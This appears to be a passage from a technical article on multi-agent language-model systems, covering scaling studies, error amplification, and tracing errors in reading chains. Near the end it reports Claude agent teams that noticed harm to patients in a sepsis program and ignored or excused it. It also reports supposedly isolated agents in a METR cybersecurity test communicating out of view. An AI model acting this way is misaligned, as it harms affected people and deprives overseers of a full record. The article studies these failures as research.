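In the financial tasks, one agent could study company filings while others looked into regulation or business operations. The Minecraft tasks had no such division. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. The centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

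On software repair, all four teams did worse than the single agent, by 2% to 15%. On the command-line tasks, the results ranged from a 2% gain for independent agents to a 19% loss for the centralized team. These two sets had only 20 tasks each, so each score is typically uncertain by about 20 points either way.

#### The formula

Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts the success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools, the single agent's score, the number of agents and measured features of the arrangement, such as how many messages the agents exchange. They tested it on configurations left out of the fitting, using *R*², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average.

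The first version of the formula reached 0.513 on four sets of tasks and 0.373 on all six. A much simpler formula, using only capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360. Measuring how the agents coordinate therefore helped very little in predicting the success rate.

Choosing an arrangement is easier than predicting its score, because the formula only has to rank the arrangements correctly. It picked the best of the five in 87% of the left-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a forecast from capability alone. But these configurations came from the same task sets as those used to fit the formula. When the researchers left out a whole set, the formula predicted its success rates poorly.

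They also tried the formula on three newer models doing the web-search tasks. It predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, with a success rate of 56%.

| Model | Single agent | Hybrid team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 39% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 40% | 48% |

The forecast was wrong each time. For GPT-5.2, a developer who followed it would have done worse than with a single agent. All three models have the same rating on the capability index, so the formula gave them identical forecasts even though their single-agent scores differed by up to 11 points. The formula's predictions for the centralized team were much more accurate, with an average error of 3%.

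#### The 45% rule

The study also includes a simpler rule: adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule held for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and task set in the two later additions. It is plausible because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement.

The statistical support is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They call the rule their most robust finding because the single agent's score still predicts success after a correction for the small number of task sets (*p* = 0.004). But this shows only that teams also do better on tasks where a single agent does well. The term for the rule itself, which combines the single agent's score with the number of agents, is not significant after the same correction (*p* = 0.105). A related term, which combines the single agent's score with error amplification, remains significant.

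#### Applying the forecast to long texts

None of the five arrangements is a chain of readers. The independent agents also differ from parallel workers, because they all attempt the same task with access to the same tools, whereas each parallel worker has a chunk that the others never see. Removing a parallel worker would leave part of the text unread, while three independent agents reduced to two would only make one fewer attempt at the task. A developer therefore can't use the 87% accuracy to choose between Chain-of-Agents and Graph of Agents.

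The contrast between finance and Minecraft is more useful because it agrees with the theory and the benchmark results, and because a developer can often tell from the question alone whether its parts depend on one another.

### Error amplification

The most striking numbers in the scaling study concern errors. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and a centralized team only 4.4 times, because its lead agent checks the others' work before combining it. It would be easy to conclude that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one agent. They do not:

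| Arrangement | Reported amplification | Failure rate | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |

The last two columns follow from the average success rates. The single agent fails 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often. According to the later version of the study, the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are separate from this ratio of failure rates and come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' logs. They are estimates of how errors multiply during the work, and many of those errors never affect whether the task succeeds.

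Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, objects that these are aggregate ratios over very different tasks and arrangements. They support the conclusion that a checking step suppresses errors, but a developer can't use them to calculate the failure rate of a particular system. The study that produced the ratios also uses one amplification figure per arrangement for every task. In its later version, amplification had no significant effect of its own on success once the formula included the other features. The first version found significant harm from amplification in tasks with many tools, but this effect disappeared with the two additional sets.

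#### A simple model of checking

Banu gives a model that makes the benefit of checking clearer. Suppose that *n* agents each make an error with probability *p*, independently, and that any one error spoils the result. The result is then wrong with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, the probability falls to

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

If three agents each have an error rate of 10%, the failure rate is 27.1% without a reviewer and 14.3% with a reviewer who catches half the errors. These rates are 2.71 and 1.43 times that of a single agent. In this model, the amplification can never exceed the number of agents, which is another sign that the 17.2 measured for three agents is a different quantity.

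The model fits some long-text tasks better than others. If the task is to count how many contracts in a collection contain a certain clause, a single wrong count makes the total wrong, but a manager who needs only one fact from one chunk may be able to ignore a false report from another.

#### A false statement in a chain and in parallel

If each of 32 workers has a 1% chance of writing something false, at least one of them does so in about 28% of runs. This rate is the same however the developer connects the workers, but the connections determine what happens to the false statement afterwards.

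In a single chain, every worker after the mistaken one reads the false statement. If the mistake is equally likely at any position, an average of 15.5 later workers build on it. With four groups of eight, the average is 3.5, and the other three groups are unaffected. With parallel workers, it is zero. A later worker can correct the mistake only if its own chunk contains evidence against it, because it can't look at the chunk where the mistake began. The spread of the phrase "not mentioned" through Chain-of-Agents is a severe example of this problem.

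A false document causes a slightly different problem, because the worker that reads it may summarize it perfectly. If another document contradicts it, parallel workers send both versions to the manager, which can at least detect the conflict. In a chain, a worker in the middle may pick one version and pass on only that. Contradictory summaries can confuse a manager, as they did in Chain-of-Agents, but they could also alert a person to a false source. Graph of Agents tends to group documents on the same subject, so a single worker is likely to read both versions before the manager does.

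When two answers conflicted, LongAgent had one agent reread the chunks behind both. The manager in the scaling study's centralized team has a similar role. Kim and colleagues measured how often agents failed to use facts that the work had already established, which is close to context loss. The rate was 24.1% for independent agents, 11.2% for decentralized ones and 8.3% for centralized ones. Misunderstood messages and similar coordination failures occurred at a rate of 12.4% in the hybrid team, against 1.8% in the centralized team, so additional links between agents can create errors as well as help catch them.

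### Problems that every agent leaves to the others

A check helps only if some agent treats it as part of its job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used five Claude models to compare how single agents and teams of the same model weigh safety against business goals.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000, but no program could do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else brought the average to $1,445. The agents had to choose which goal to give up.

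Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent doing the whole job with a team in which a project manager divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a separate agent. They typically ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times. The table shows the change in the safety score, in percentage points, when a team replaced the single agent. In the second task, the agents built a news recommender, and safety meant keeping misinformation out of its top 50 articles.

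| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest drop on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer could not have predicted either drop from the single agent's behaviour or from the other drop. On ten consulting tasks, teams of Opus 4.1 also wrote proposals that were less ethical than a single agent's, while the gap was smaller for most of the other models.

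#### Diffusion of responsibility

To explain the drops, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the logs and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Agents kept to their assigned parts, and when they did notice a problem elsewhere, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to someone else. This is diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group are less likely to help in an emergency.

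Across the five models, the single agent's safety score on the sepsis task was 24.1 points higher than the team's. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 3.9 points. This is good evidence that the three behaviours matter, though a statistical adjustment can't prove that they caused the gap. On the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

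Reviews by other agents and a shared group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a document of system-wide safety requirements with a safety lead, an agent authorized to change any part of the program. The document alone made agents more cautious but did not make them test more. The lead restored much of the testing and fixing.

All these teams wrote programs or proposals, and all used Claude models, so the gaps may be a different size in reading tasks. But responsibility is divided in a similar way, because no agent in a chain has to make sure that the notes support every hop of the question. MemReread comes closest to having such an agent, since its model checks whether anything is missing and can go back to the text. An agent that only reviewed the notes would be a weaker safeguard, because it could not recover a sentence that worker 9 had left out.

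### Tracing an error

When a chain gives a wrong answer, a person who knows the correct one can usually find where it went wrong if the system stored the summaries. They first find the chunk that contains the missing fact and check whether its worker recorded it. If it did, a later worker dropped the fact. If the text states the fact only once, no worker after that can restore it, so the person can find where it was lost with a binary search of the summaries. With 32 summaries, this takes about five checks.

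The same search works within each group in Graph of Agents, and a group of eight needs only about three checks. But the person also has to know which group each chunk belonged to, in what order the workers read, and which other chunks the system could have chosen. A developer can log all of this, including the similarity scores, which gives a complete record of what the system did but a less satisfying explanation of why. For example, the developer can see from the log that chunk 9 went into the group on Zambian politics because its vector was nearest to that group's centre, but can't easily tell which sentences in the chunk put the vector there.

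A developer can test an explanation by changing one decision and running the system again. If moving chunk 9 to the group with chunk 2 produces the right answer, the grouping was probably at fault. But results can vary between runs even without a change, so the developer should run both arrangements several times. The same applies to testing a different order in a chain. For systems that plan their own work, developers can also use the log comparison method of Karan Gupta and colleagues to find the first difference between a successful run and a failed one.

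These methods assume that the log records every communication path between the agents. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity test had communicated with one another. Workers that can only read a prompt and return a summary can't do this, but agents with shared files or internet access may have a channel that the developer's diagram omits.

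Finding the step where a run failed is also easier than assigning blame, as disagreements among annotators of failed agent runs have shown. If worker 5 drops Nujoma, whom worker 2 had recorded, and worker 9 ignores Pohamba, worker 5 made the first visible mistake. But its chunk may have given it no reason to keep the name, and a different reading order might have prevented both omissions. In a fixed pipeline, the developer chose that order for every text, so the error can be traced to the design. In an input-dependent structure, the cause may be a similarity score that was slightly too low for this one question, and correcting that case could change the route for many others.
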